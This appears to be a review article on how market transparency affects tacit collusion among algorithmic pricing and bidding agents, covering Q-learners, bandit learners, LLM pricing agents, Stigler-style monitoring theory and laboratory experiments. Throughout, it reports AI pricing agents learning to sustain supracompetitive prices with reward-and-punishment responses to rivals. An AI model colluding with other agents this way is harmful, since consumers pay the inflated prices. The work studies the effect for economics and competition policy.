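# Market transparency and collusion among AI pricing and bidding agents

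## Prices, rivals and information: the background

A pricing algorithm is a program that sets a seller's prices, and a bidding algorithm is one that sets a bidder's offers in an auction. Both often use data about competitors. Market transparency is how much sellers or bidders can learn about each other's prices, bids, sales and plans, and how soon. It can be very high online. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, note that sellers on Amazon can retrieve the current and past prices of any product with a simple query. By 2015 algorithms helped set the prices of roughly a third of the top 1,600 products there, according to a survey by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, and by 2018 the average price on the site reportedly changed every ten minutes.

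In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were using software that set each seller's price from the other's. Both listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. The biologist Michael Eisen watched the listings and worked out both pricing rules in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a post that the AI Incident Database reprints. Once a day the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Together the two steps multiplied each price by about 1.268, a rise of about 27% a day. The prices peaked on 18 April at nearly $23.7 million, for a book that Eisen had found second-hand from $35.54. The next day profnath dropped its price to $106.23 and bordeebook followed at $134.97.

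The two sellers did not collude, and presumably neither sold a copy. Each program multiplied the other seller's visible price by a constant, so the spiral would have stopped if either price had been hidden from the other seller. Most pricing software is less crude, and prices that settle 20% too high are a more serious worry than prices that explode, because customers pay them. The question is whether the information that pricing and bidding agents have about one another leads them to such prices without any agreement, and if so, which information.

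### The standard test market

Outsiders to a real market seldom know costs or demand, so they cannot say what the competitive price would have been. Most experiments therefore use a simulated market in which the researcher can calculate it. The usual one comes from Calvano and colleagues. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, adopted it for language models, and so did Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*

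Two sellers offer similar products and choose their prices at the same moment, period after period. Customers buy from seller 1, from seller 2 or from neither. Seller 1's share of the customers follows a logit formula:

q₁ = exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) ÷ [exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + exp((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

Here p is price and a is quality, which is 2 for both products in the standard market. The outside option, a₀, is the appeal of buying nothing and equals 0. The differentiation parameter, μ, is 0.25. The smaller μ is, the more readily customers switch for a small price difference. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so seller 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

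The competitive benchmark in this market is the one-shot Nash price, which is the price each seller would choose in a one-off game given the other's price. Setting the derivative of profit to zero gives a markup over cost of μ ÷ (1 − own share), and both sellers satisfy that condition only at a price of about 1.47. The monopoly benchmark, about 1.92, is the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit. The markup is then μ ÷ (share of customers who buy nothing), because a joint owner loses little when a customer moves from one product to the other.

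At the competitive price, each seller serves 47% of customers and earns 0.223 per period. At the monopoly price, each serves 36% and earns 0.337, about 50% more. But the monopoly price is not stable by itself. If one seller stays at 1.92, the other does best for that period by cutting to about 1.66, which raises its own profit to 0.41 and leaves its rival with 0.20, less than under competition. For the monopoly price to last, something must make that cut unattractive or keep the seller from finding it.

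Some researchers use a variant with identical products, where the cheaper seller takes every customer and the competitive price falls to cost. In their 2025 survey, Bichler and colleagues argue that if collusion does not appear in such simple models, it is even less likely in messier markets, and that if it does appear, it is a strong sign of a wider problem. The second claim seems shaky, because the constant demand and permanent rival in these models give a slow learner time to find a high price.

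### The elevation index

To compare results, researchers place them on a scale between the two benchmarks. The elevation index for prices is

(price − competitive price) ÷ (monopoly price − competitive price),

which is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at the monopoly benchmark. Take a price of 1.80. It lies 22% above the competitive price, and its index is 0.33 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.73 (0.72 if one carries the benchmarks to three decimals). The monopoly price itself is only 31% above the competitive one, so in this market each percentage point of elevation adds roughly 0.03 to the index.

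Some papers apply the same formula to profits, which gives higher numbers. Two sellers at 1.80 score about 0.73 on prices but 0.90 on profits, because profit barely changes as the price nears its best level. The figures of 70% to 90% from Calvano and colleagues are based on profits. Tran and Yu computed both indices for one set of learning algorithms and got 0.73 on prices and 0.86 on profits. A reader who compared the 0.86 with another paper's price index could mistake the difference in measures for a difference in behaviour.

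Other differences in measurement also make results hard to compare across studies. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports percentages above the competitive price, which can be converted to an index only with the benchmarks of the market it studies. For identical products, *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) sets zero at cost and one at the price ceiling. A low reading can also result from the list of prices available to the agents. Calvano and colleagues allow only 15 prices, and if the nearest available price is just above the competitive one, the profit index already reads about 0.12. The price and profit indices can also disagree. One small untrained language model that Tran and Yu tested scored 13 on the price index but −1.7 on the profit index because it had priced itself out of the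 market.

### High prices, tacit collusion and agreements

A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive benchmark, even if it results only from a poor learning rule. Tacit collusion occurs when sellers sustain such prices without an agreement because each expects the others to react if it cuts its price. They typically do this through a reward-and-punishment strategy, in which a seller keeps its price high while its rival does and cuts it for a time after the rival cuts. In an illegal agreement, by contrast, the sellers communicate and settle on a plan. *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) describes two imaginary merchants who meet in a tavern to discuss raising their prices together, then drop the idea because the deal would be illegal. US law has banned such deals for more than a century. Two programs can reach the same price by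 trial and error without such a meeting, so tacit collusion can do the same damage but in most cases breaks no law.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design, while Calvano and colleagues reserve "collusion" for prices that rest on reward and punishment. Tran and Yu show that the broad definition can cover very different behavior. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period, and observed how its rival responded. Two pairs of small trained language models had both settled on prices at twice their cost, with nearly equal profits, but the rival matched the cut in full in one pair and did not respond in the other.

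Keppo and colleagues reply, in effect, that elevated prices hurt consumers whatever causes them, and that measuring outcomes is the only feasible test for systems this opaque. They are surely right about consumer harm, but the cause matters a great deal for the question of transparency. Hiding rivals' prices can weaken a punishment strategy, since a seller cannot punish a price cut it never detects, but it will do little about sellers who were already ignoring each other.

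### Four kinds of agent

What an agent can do with information depends on how it learns.

A Q-learner is a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a table of the long-run value of each price in each observed situation. In Calvano and colleagues' design, the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so 15 possible prices make 225 situations and 3,375 table entries. The program usually picks the price with the highest entry but sometimes picks at random, and after each period it adjusts one entry based on what it earned. A discount factor between 0 and 1, usually 0.95, sets the weight of next period's profit relative to this period's. Because the table includes the rival's previous price, the program can learn to respond differently to high and low prices. It has no model of demand and learns slowly. At mid-range settings, the algorithms needed an average of 850,000 periods to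 settle.

Bandit learners, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, need much less information, using only the profits their own past prices earned. One common version, Exp3, gives each price a weight that grows with the profit it has earned, then picks prices at random in proportion to those weights. Another, UCB, favours prices with high average profits but adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried. When a rival cuts its price, such a program registers only a drop in its own profit. Bichler and colleagues, in the 2025 survey, consider bandit learning the best model of real pricing software, because sellers on large platforms rarely know the demand function or their competitors' strategies.

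A full-information learner can also work out what every other price would have earned. Suppose both sellers in the standard market charge 1.80 and earn 0.327. A bandit learner would have to try 1.60 to find out what it earns. A program that sees the rival's 1.80 and knows the logit formula can calculate that 1.60 would have earned 0.363, and can do the same for every price on the list after each period. Bichler and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper that seeing the rival's price turns a bandit problem into a full-information problem only if the seller also knows demand.

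The newest type is the LLM pricing agent, a large language model that receives market data in a written prompt and returns a price. Most later work follows the design used by Fish and colleagues. Their prompt instructs the agent to maximise long-run profit, states its unit cost, and discourages prices above a certain ceiling. It also lists every seller's prices and the agent's own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, and includes notes the model wrote to itself in the previous period. It does not give the demand function or mention that the competitor is a computer. Because these agents are not trained in the market, they need hundreds of periods, while a Q-learner needs hundreds of thousands.

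With language models, designers also choose whether the agent sees rivals' prices, whether it gets the history raw or as a summary, and how many periods the history covers. The units matter too. Tran and Yu multiplied every price and cost by ten, which leaves the economics unchanged, yet the price index changed in six of the seven set-ups they tried with openly available models.

### Kinds of market information

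"More transparency" can mean very different things, as the table sets out.

| Distinction | One kind | Its opposite | Why it may matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Past prices | Future intentions | Past prices reveal a cut; stated intentions let sellers test a rise before they lose sales |
| Detail | Individual sellers | Aggregates | An average blurs who cut, and by how much |
| Access | Public | Non-public, such as costs or occupancy | A competitor could not see non-public data in the open market |
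| Audience | Sellers only | Buyers as well | Buyers who can compare prices reward the cheaper seller |
| Subject | Rivals | Demand | Knowledge of demand shows what a cut would earn |

Price transparency can make collusion easier or harder, depending on who sees the prices. When only sellers see them, a seller can more easily notice that a rival has cut its price (monitoring), which makes punishment possible. When buyers see them too, a price cut wins more customers, so sellers are more tempted to make one.

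The same information can also affect different agents differently. In the winner-takes-all market of Bichler and colleagues' 2026 experiments, seeing the rival's price sped up competition. Pairs of full-information learners reached the competitive region within the first 10,000 periods, while markets of bandit and reinforcement learners took a median of 600,000. Yet in the same type of market, language models that received raw histories with rivals' prices and named one price per period could hold prices well above cost. The language models that competed harder saw summarised histories and also returned probabilities over many prices, so the difference in what the models saw may not explain the whole contrast.

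Who has the information also matters. Keppo and colleagues gave two language-model sellers unequal access to each other's past prices, and prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level. They argue that the seller with less data cannot reliably detect a price cut, and so cannot credibly threaten to punish one.

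## Why a visible price cut is easier to punish

A seller that undercuts its rival gains immediately and is punished later, if at all. Economists worked out this trade-off for firms run by people decades before pricing algorithms existed. The argument by Keppo and colleagues about sellers with unequal data rests on the same trade-off.

### The condition for a lasting high price

Suppose two sellers charge the same high price. Each earns C per period as long as both keep to it, and N per period if they compete. A seller that undercuts while the other holds its price earns D in that period, which is more than C. Assume both follow a grim trigger strategy, in which they charge the competitive price forever once a seller notices a cut. Let r be the probability that the rival notices a cut, and δ the discount factor.

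The cheat gains D − C immediately. With probability r, it then loses C − N in every later period. Next period's loss counts for δ(C − N) today, the following one for δ²(C − N), and so on, and the whole series adds up to δ(C − N)/(1 − δ). Undercutting therefore does not pay if

D − C ≤ r × δ(C − N)/(1 − δ),

and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ [(D − C) + r(C − N)].

Keppo and colleagues prove this threshold as a proposition. A seller that plans to go on cheating until its rival notices faces the same condition as one that cheats once. Because r describes what the *rival* can see, better data about a competitor restrains the competitor but not the seller that holds the data.

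In the standard test market, at the monopoly price of 1.92, C is 0.337, N is 0.223 and D, for the best undercut, is 0.412. A seller that undercuts therefore gains 0.074 once and loses 0.115 in each period after its rival notices. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which neither seller gains by undercutting, for the monopoly price and for a lower price of 1.60.

| Chance that the rival notices a cut | Both charge 1.92 | Both charge 1.60 |
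|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

Keppo and colleagues model only one kind of cheating, a drop to the competitive price. In the test market, that drop would earn 0.368, and the threshold with certain detection would be only 0.21. The most profitable undercut is a harder test, and a profit-maximising cheat would choose it.

Delay has a similar effect. Suppose the rival always notices, but only after the cheat has earned D for L periods. The cheat then compares earning C for ever with earning D for L periods and N after that, so the high price holds if δ^L is at least (D − C)/(D − N). That ratio is 0.393 at the monopoly price, so the threshold for δ is 0.393^(1/L), which is 0.79 if a cut stays hidden for four periods and 0.93 for twelve. Software that checks a rival's website before each repricing reduces L to one.

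Sellers can meet this condition easily. At the usual discount factor of 0.95, the monopoly price in the test market survives a detection probability as low as 3.4%, or a delay of 18 periods. If a period is a year, a seller would undercut only if the cut could stay secret for more than 18 years. Real cartels often collapse much sooner, so something other than patience probably limits them. The condition shows when a high price can last once both sellers charge it and understand the threat. It does not cover how they reach that point, and a learning algorithm may never reach it.

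The test market also has no random demand. If one seller cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66, the other's share of customers falls from 36% to 22%, and only a price cut can explain the fall. A seller that understood this would detect every cut without seeing its rival's prices. Keeping prices secret hides a cut only where sales also change for other reasons, as they do in nearly all real markets.

### Secret cuts and false alarms

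George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) made detection central to the theory of collusion. It assumed that sellers would like to charge the monopoly price together, and argued that secret price-cutting stops them. Sellers that detect cuts slowly and incompletely must either collude only in the parts of the market they can police or settle for prices not much above the competitive level. A lower collusive price is easier to sustain because undercutting it gains less. At 1.60, in the right-hand column of the table, the gain is so small that even a one-in-ten chance of detection deters a moderately patient seller.

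Stigler also worked out which cuts stay secret. If a rival hears of any one discount with probability p, it hears of at least one out of n discounts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, that is 63% for 100 customers and 99.996% for 1,000. A rival will therefore learn of discounts to many small buyers but may miss discounts to a few large ones. A cut to a list price on a website is the extreme case, because it is visible to every shopper and so can be read by every competitor's software. Stigler thought the ideal way to detect price cuts was for buyers to open sealed bids in public and identify each bidder and its price.

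A seller that cannot see its rivals' prices must infer a price cut from the customers it loses, but some customers leave anyway. Stigler calculated how much business a seller could take by secretly cutting its price before the loss looked suspicious, defined as one standard deviation more departures than usual. With two sellers and 20 buyers who each return to the same seller 95% of the time, the cheat could raise its sales by 6.9%. With 400 buyers, the figure drops to 1.5% because chance departures average out. With 20 buyers who return only 80% of the time, it rises to 12.6%.

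A seller who suspects a rival of cheating can also be wrong. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled sellers who choose how much to produce and observe only the market price, which depends on total output and a random demand shock. A low price may mean that somebody overproduced or that demand was weak, and no seller can tell which. The sellers agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, everyone produces the competitive amount for a fixed number of periods, then returns to restricted output.

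In the equilibrium of this model, nobody cheats, but price wars still break out. The sellers know that weak demand caused the low price, but they must still punish it, because if they forgave low prices, overproducing would become safe. Suppose a false alarm occurs in 5% of collusive periods and each one leads to ten periods of competition. The sellers then spend a third of their time in price wars, and at the profits of the standard test market they would average about 0.30 per period instead of 0.337. More precise information about output would let them punish less often. Because price wars sustain collusion in this model, Green and Porter argued that antitrust authorities should not read repeated price wars as a sign that collusion keeps failing, as they had tended to do. They thought a scheme this complex would normally need an explicit agreement, although a tacit one was logically possible.

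*The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Kandori, 1992) generalizes this intuition, proving that the set of profits players can sustain in equilibrium expands when the signal they observe becomes more informative. One signal is more informative than another, in the sense of the statistician David Blackwell, if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. When all sellers see the same signal, they can agree to ignore any extra detail, so it cannot reduce the profits they can sustain. The expanded set still contains the competitive outcome, so better monitoring makes higher prices possible but does not guarantee them.

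### When information helps the cheat

The agreement to ignore detail breaks down once sellers hold information privately, because nobody can make a rival forget what it knows. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) separates three effects of better information: it exposes cheating, helps a cartel fit its prices to market conditions, and helps an individual member choose the best time and price to cheat. In the notation above, the last effect raises D, which raises the threshold.

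Knowledge of demand can force colluding sellers to lower their price even when they see each other's prices perfectly. In Rotemberg and Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), the gain from undercutting depends on demand today, while the punishment depends on average demand in the future. When sellers can see that today is a boom, undercutting is unusually tempting, so they have to lower the collusive price until it no longer is.

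*Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (Wang and Ye, 2026) works through a simple example. Two sellers offer identical products at zero cost, and the one with the lower price p sells θ − p units. Booms (θ = 10) and slumps (θ = 6) are equally likely, and the monopoly price is 5 in a boom and 3 in a slump. Sellers who cannot observe demand do best by always charging 4, which they can sustain if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Sellers who can observe demand need a discount factor of at least 0.595 to sustain the monopoly price in booms.

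At a discount factor of 0.55, the informed sellers can sustain a price of only about 1.7 in a boom, compared with 3 in a slump. Their joint profit averages 11.6 per period, while sellers who know nothing about demand earn 16. When sellers are more patient, the informed ones earn more than the uninformed, 17 per period, because they can charge the monopoly price in each state. An intermediary that observes demand can do better for impatient sellers by revealing slumps and obscuring booms. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) prove in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* that this form of disclosure is optimal. As real-world evidence, Rotemberg and Saloner cite price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, and cement prices that moved against the business cycle.

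Some cartels have deliberately kept members from seeing one another's figures. Sugaya and Wolitzky report that firms in the isostatic graphite cartel passed around a calculator into which each secretly entered its sales, so that everyone saw only the total. Members of cartels in plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and low-density polyethylene gave their figures to an intermediary, which returned aggregates. These cartels were plainly illegal, so they probably did not withhold the figures out of respect for antitrust law.

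Sugaya and Wolitzky's explanation depends on each firm in these cartels selling only in its home territory. A firm notices when an outsider sells there, and it can set its home price from its own costs and demand. Detailed figures about the other firms therefore don't help it monitor or coordinate with them. But a potential invader can use such figures to learn where demand is strong and what price it has to beat. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, under these assumptions, more precise information never reduces how patient firms must be to sustain the cartel, and that under some further conditions it strictly increases the patience required.

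One example in the paper has ten firms, each with a cost of 0 in its home market and 1 elsewhere. Demand in each market is either high (4) or low (3), and total demand stays constant. If a market's demand stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.9, the paper's formulas give an invader who sees only the industry total an expected gain of 1.07 in a typical foreign market. An invader who sees every firm's prices and sales expects 1.35, or 26% more, because it can price just below each home firm, while the uninformed invader does best by pricing below the lower of the two likely home prices to be sure of winning.

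Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2026), in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, found the same caution in a bidding ring that had been caught. When its members worried about defection, the ring kept the planned winning bid secret from the firms that had agreed to lose. Any of these firms that wanted to defect then had to guess how low to bid, and might still lose the auction.

Neither case overturns Stigler's view. The bidding ring hid the price a member was about to bid, whereas punishment requires knowing the price a seller has already charged. The territorial cartels could hide data because intrusion was obvious without it. Sugaya and Wolitzky themselves cite a companion result in which full transparency is optimal for sellers who compete on price with differentiated products and linear demand. The test market uses logit demand, so that theorem does not strictly cover it, but its two sellers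 compete for the same customers, so it seems much closer to the theorem's setting than to a territorial cartel. For most pricing agents, Stigler's view seems the better default.

### Buyers who can compare prices

Transparency towards buyers also raises D, the profit from undercutting. If two sellers offer identical products and buyers are fully informed, the one that undercuts takes the whole market. D is then twice C, N is zero and the threshold is 0.5, compared with 0.39 in the test market. With four such sellers, the threshold is 0.75.

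Buyers who compare prices also make competition harsher, so a seller that sets off a price war loses more. A common argument for price-comparison sites leaves out this punishment. In the test market, a smaller μ, the parameter that measures how reluctant customers are to switch, can represent better-informed buyers. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.10 raises D from 0.41 to 0.57 but also cuts N from 0.22 to 0.10, and the threshold barely moves, from 0.39 to 0.40. The competitive price falls from 1.47 to 1.20. Informed buyers therefore gain a lot if sellers compete, but in this market they do little to stop sellers from colluding.

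### What people do with rivals' results

All these models assume sellers who calculate. People in laboratory markets often do something simpler, and it can turn the effect of transparency around.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition*, recruited 96 participants in Berlin and assigned them to groups of four, who acted as sellers of similar products for 40 periods. Everyone knew demand and costs and had an on-screen profit calculator. Sellers chose quantities in some groups and prices in others. After each period, half the groups of each kind learned only the average choice of the other three sellers. The other half also saw each rival's choice and profit. The table shows average prices over the last 20 periods.

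| Sellers chose | Saw averages only | Saw each rival's choice and profit | Competitive benchmark | Monopoly benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 76.3 | 52.2 | 76.5 | 151 |
| Prices | 45.2 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 151 |

When sellers chose quantities, the detailed feedback lowered the price from almost exactly the competitive benchmark to far below it, with a price elevation index of about −0.33. Every group with this feedback produced more than every group without it. When sellers chose prices, the difference was small and not statistically significant, which matters here because pricing agents choose prices.

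Imitation explains the fall. As long as the price exceeds cost, the seller that produces most earns most, but if the others copy it, total output rises and everybody's profit shrinks. Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1997 that when products are identical, this imitation drives the price down to cost. In the quantity-setting groups with detailed feedback, half of all choices were within 10% of the previous period's most profitable choice, while only 32% were that close to the best response to the others' average. Huck and colleagues suggest that people are more reluctant to copy a low price than a high output, because they can see at once that a low price shrinks the margin on each unit.

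The experiment is a weak test of Stigler's argument, as its authors acknowledge. Demand was certain, and even the less informed groups saw the average of their rivals' choices, so a large cut would have shown up in that average. No group came near the monopoly price in either condition, so there was no collusion for better monitoring to sustain.

The kind of feedback matters as well as the amount. Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, had groups of three choose quantities under three information treatments. They expected each treatment to encourage a different habit: copying the most successful seller, which should lead to the fully competitive outcome; forming beliefs about rivals and responding to them, which should lead to the one-shot Nash outcome; or following the seller that sets the best example for the group, which should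 lead to collusion. The results largely fitted these predictions. In an earlier version of the study, as Huck and colleagues report, sellers competed slightly less hard when they saw each rival's quantity without its profit than when they saw both. *Information and Learning in Oligopoly* (2013), an experiment that tracked which information participants looked up, had a similar result. Participants who examined individual rivals' strategies tended to copy the most successful one.

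Pricing agents are usually not led to copy more profitable rivals, because neither a Q-learner's table nor the standard prompt for language models includes rivals' profits. An agent that knew a rival's costs and sales could calculate that rival's profits, but a Q-learner's update rule doesn't make it copy other agents.

The fierce competition may also be temporary. Most of these experiments lasted about 50 periods. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) shortened each period to four seconds and ran 1,200 of them, with two or three sellers who saw one another's quantities and profits but did not know the profit formula. In the first 50 periods output rose to highly competitive levels, as in the earlier experiments. It then began to fall, often reaching the Nash level after about 100 periods and continuing down. It ended almost at the monopoly level with two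 sellers and, on average, at a strongly collusive level with three.

The participants matched the others' quantities and kept moving in any direction that had raised their own profit, turning back when it fell. They never learned their best responses, so they were not applying the textbook calculation. Matching happened to work as a punishment, because a seller that expanded soon saw the others expand too. When a seller returned to low output, the others soon followed. Participants received the same feedback throughout the session. They first used it to copy an aggressive seller, and later to respond to aggression.

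Having more sellers seems to prevent the change. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the experiment and got the same result with two sellers. With four sellers, no group became permanently collusive in 1,200 periods, and average output stayed above the Nash level.

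## How Q-learning agents use rivals' past prices

The people in Friedman and colleagues' experiment gradually reached collusive output without knowing how their profits were determined. A Q-learning program starts with even less information. It observes its own profit and last period's prices, and must learn by trial and error whether the rival's price matters. Waltman and Kaymak simulated such programs in 2008, but the research grew quickly only after the 2020 paper by Calvano and colleagues.

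### One update of the table

In a Q-learner's table, each row stands for a state (last period's pair of prices) and each column for a price the program could charge now. The entry Q(s, p) estimates the total discounted profit from charging p in state s and choosing the best-looking prices afterwards. The program revises the entry it has just used by this formula:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × highest entry in the next state's row]

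The learning rate α is the weight on the newest experience and is set to 0.15 in the main experiment. The discount factor δ is 0.95.

Suppose both sellers charged 1.80 last period. Staying there earns 0.327 per period, which is worth 0.327 ÷ 0.05 = 6.54 if it lasts for ever, and the entry for 1.80 has reached that value. The entry for 1.60 happens to stand at 6.60, so the program cuts its price. The rival stays at 1.80 and the cut earns 0.363. But the next state is now (1.60, 1.80), and the best entry in that row is only 6.00, because the rival has tended to price low after such a cut. The revised entry is

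0.85 × 6.60 + 0.15 × (0.363 + 0.95 × 6.00) = 6.52,

which is below 6.54, so the next time this state comes up the program will hold its price. The cut earned more than holding would have, and its entry still fell. Retaliation can influence a Q-learner only in this way, and a rival can retaliate only if its own state changes when somebody cuts.

The program explores less over time, picking a price at random in period t with probability e^(−βt). With β at 0.000004, it still explores 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but only 2% after a million. Calvano and colleagues count a session as converged once neither program's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 consecutive periods. No theorem guaranteed convergence, because each program learns about a rival that is also changing, but nearly all sessions converged.

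### The forced price cut

The 2020 study covered 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 sessions for each experiment. At the settings Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the profit index averaged 85%. The two programs ended at the same constant price in 28% of sessions and at different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, their prices cycled, usually between two price pairs. The profit index was 64% with three sellers and still 56% with four. By contrast, human groups of four in the long experiment by Oechssler and colleagues never became permanently collusive.

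High profits could mean only that the programs had failed to find a profitable price cut. To check, the researchers waited for convergence, then made one program charge the most profitable price against its rival's current price for a single period. Afterward, they let both programs follow their learned rules again and tracked the prices. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded with a price of about 1.54, roughly regardless of the size of the cut. In most cases, prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and from a starting price of 1.78 it lowered the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3% to 4% on average.

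After a small price cut, both programs first lowered their prices further. Calvano and colleagues took this as evidence of punishment, because a system that drifts mechanically back to its resting point should not first move away from it. Patience also mattered, as the theory of reward and punishment predicts. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit index fell to 16%, close to the 12% that the coarse list of prices can produce by itself. Oddly, the index rose a little at even lower discount factors.

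Timo Klein found in 2021 that pricing programs also learned to charge prices above the competitive level when sellers took turns. Each seller holds its price for two periods and responds only to the rival's current price, so with 15 prices the table needs 15 rows instead of 225. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) note in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* that Klein's result depended on how finely the price list was divided. Calvano and colleagues doubted that software that can reprice at any moment would commit to a price for two periods, and pointed out that commitment may itself make coordination easier.

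*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) varies the timing of price updates in the standard market, comparing two settings. The programs showed signs of reward and punishment at both settings in a version based on current prices, but at only one in a version based on average prices.

### Hiding or blurring the rival's price

A Q-learner can't infer a rival's price cut from its own lost sales, because its state doesn't include its sales. Researchers can therefore keep it from detecting price cuts just by removing rivals' past prices from its state.

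Calvano and colleagues removed memory, which leaves a Q-table with a single row of 15 entries. Profits ended only slightly above the level that the price list alone can produce. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves that if memoryless Q-learners keep exploring at a low rate, the long-run share of time they spend away from the competitive outcome approaches zero as that rate does. Any collusion they show in a simulation comes from insufficient learning. That may explain why Waltman and Kaymak's short-sighted programs without memory restricted output even more than their far-sighted ones with memory.

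The same kind of long-run analysis can give the opposite answer when agents have memory. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) studies sellers who repeatedly choose quantities and remember past play. It finds that, under some conditions, only collusive outcomes survive as experiments become rare, with profits near the monopoly level if the sellers are alike.

The noisy market that Green and Porter described falls between full observation of rivals and no memory. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) tests Q-learners in a version of it. Two sellers each choose an output between 70 and 105, and the market price equals a demand level, either 290 or 310, minus their total output. They would each produce 100 in competition and 75 in full collusion. Each program sees only last period's price. If a seller produced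 80 and the price was 130, its rival produced 100 if demand was strong or 80 if demand was weak. About a third of the possible prices are ambiguous like this.

The programs colluded even though they remembered only one period and so could not count the periods of a price war and then stop, as Green and Porter's sellers do. On average, they learned to set output based on the last price. When the price falls, they produce more, but the increase is small enough that the price partly recovers. Their next response is therefore milder, and the price war dies out. Price wars also break out after weak demand when no program has cheated, as in Green and Porter's model.

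The table gives the average profit index for programs that saw each seller's past output and for programs that saw only the market price.

| What the programs saw | Constant demand | Small shocks (290 or 310) | Large shocks (250 to 350) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller's past output | 84.2% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Last market price only | 89.6% | 76.3% | 71.9% |

Calzolari and colleagues estimate that imperfect monitoring lowers the profit index by 8.9 percentage points when demand shocks are small. When demand began to vary, the index fell by 13.35 points for programs that saw only the price and by 4.44 for those that also saw outputs, and the estimate is the difference between the two. But a regulator considering whether to hide sellers' outputs would start from a market where demand already varies, so the relevant comparison is between the two groups under the same shocks. By that comparison,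 hiding outputs lowers the index by only 3.5 points with small shocks and 12.5 with large ones. Either way, most of the collusive profit remained.

With constant demand, the programs that saw only the price earned more than those that saw both firms' outputs. The price is then enough to work out total output, and it requires a smaller table. Even with small shocks, there are only 37 possible prices, compared with 225 pairs of outputs, so the program updates each entry more often. Extra information can hurt a Q-learner because each added variable multiplies the number of rows it has to learn. Remembering three periods of prices instead of one lowered the profit index from 76% to 64.5%.

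Eschenbaum and colleagues, whose work Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe in their review of the field, paired programs that had been trained in separate sessions. Programs that conditioned on both sellers' prices fell back to competitive prices on average, but collusion continued when each program's state contained only its *own* last price. Such a program cannot respond to a rival's price cut, so hiding rivals' prices from Q-learners may keep prices high for reasons unrelated to punishment.

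Clemens Possnig analysed mathematically which observed variables allow sellers to learn collusion. In his 2023 analysis, as summarised in *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026), sellers choose quantities using an actor-critic method, which adjusts a decision rule directly with the help of an estimate of its value. The rules they end up with correspond to stable points of a differential equation. Sellers that condition only on last period's price can learn the competitive outcome. With richer information, they converge to a collusive equilibrium with positive probability.

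This seems at odds with the 2021 simulations, where the last price was enough. But the learning methods differ, and showing that programs can learn one outcome does not rule out others. In a later paper, *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Possnig, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues show that Q-learning programs with limited memory can learn a wide range of outcomes under several forms of monitoring. So the information an agent has seems to limit which outcomes it can learn, but does not determine which one it learns.

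### Are the punishments real?

By late 2026, the high prices were no longer in dispute. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, among the harshest critics of the 2020 interpretation, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the standard market and got an average price index of 0.67. They also reproduced the forced-cut result. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and the one-period cut lost money in 92% of them. But they dispute that this pattern amounts to punishment.

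For further tests, the researchers froze the learned tables. When they forced a seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the rival dropped its own from about 1.78 to 1.51, much as it does after a cut, and the prices then returned to their earlier levels. Epivent and Lambin had found the same thing earlier. In 89% of pairs, all 225 states led back to a single resting point, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. The researchers also paired the programs with an opponent that held a high price until it was undercut and then competed forever, and 77% of the programs undercut it within four periods.

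The 2020 study forced one program to cut its price for one period (and, as a check, for five), then let it return to its old rule. In the most damaging test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead calculated the best possible plan against each rival's frozen table, including further price cuts, and found that it raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. They conclude that high prices last because neither program ever tries the deviations that would raise its profit.

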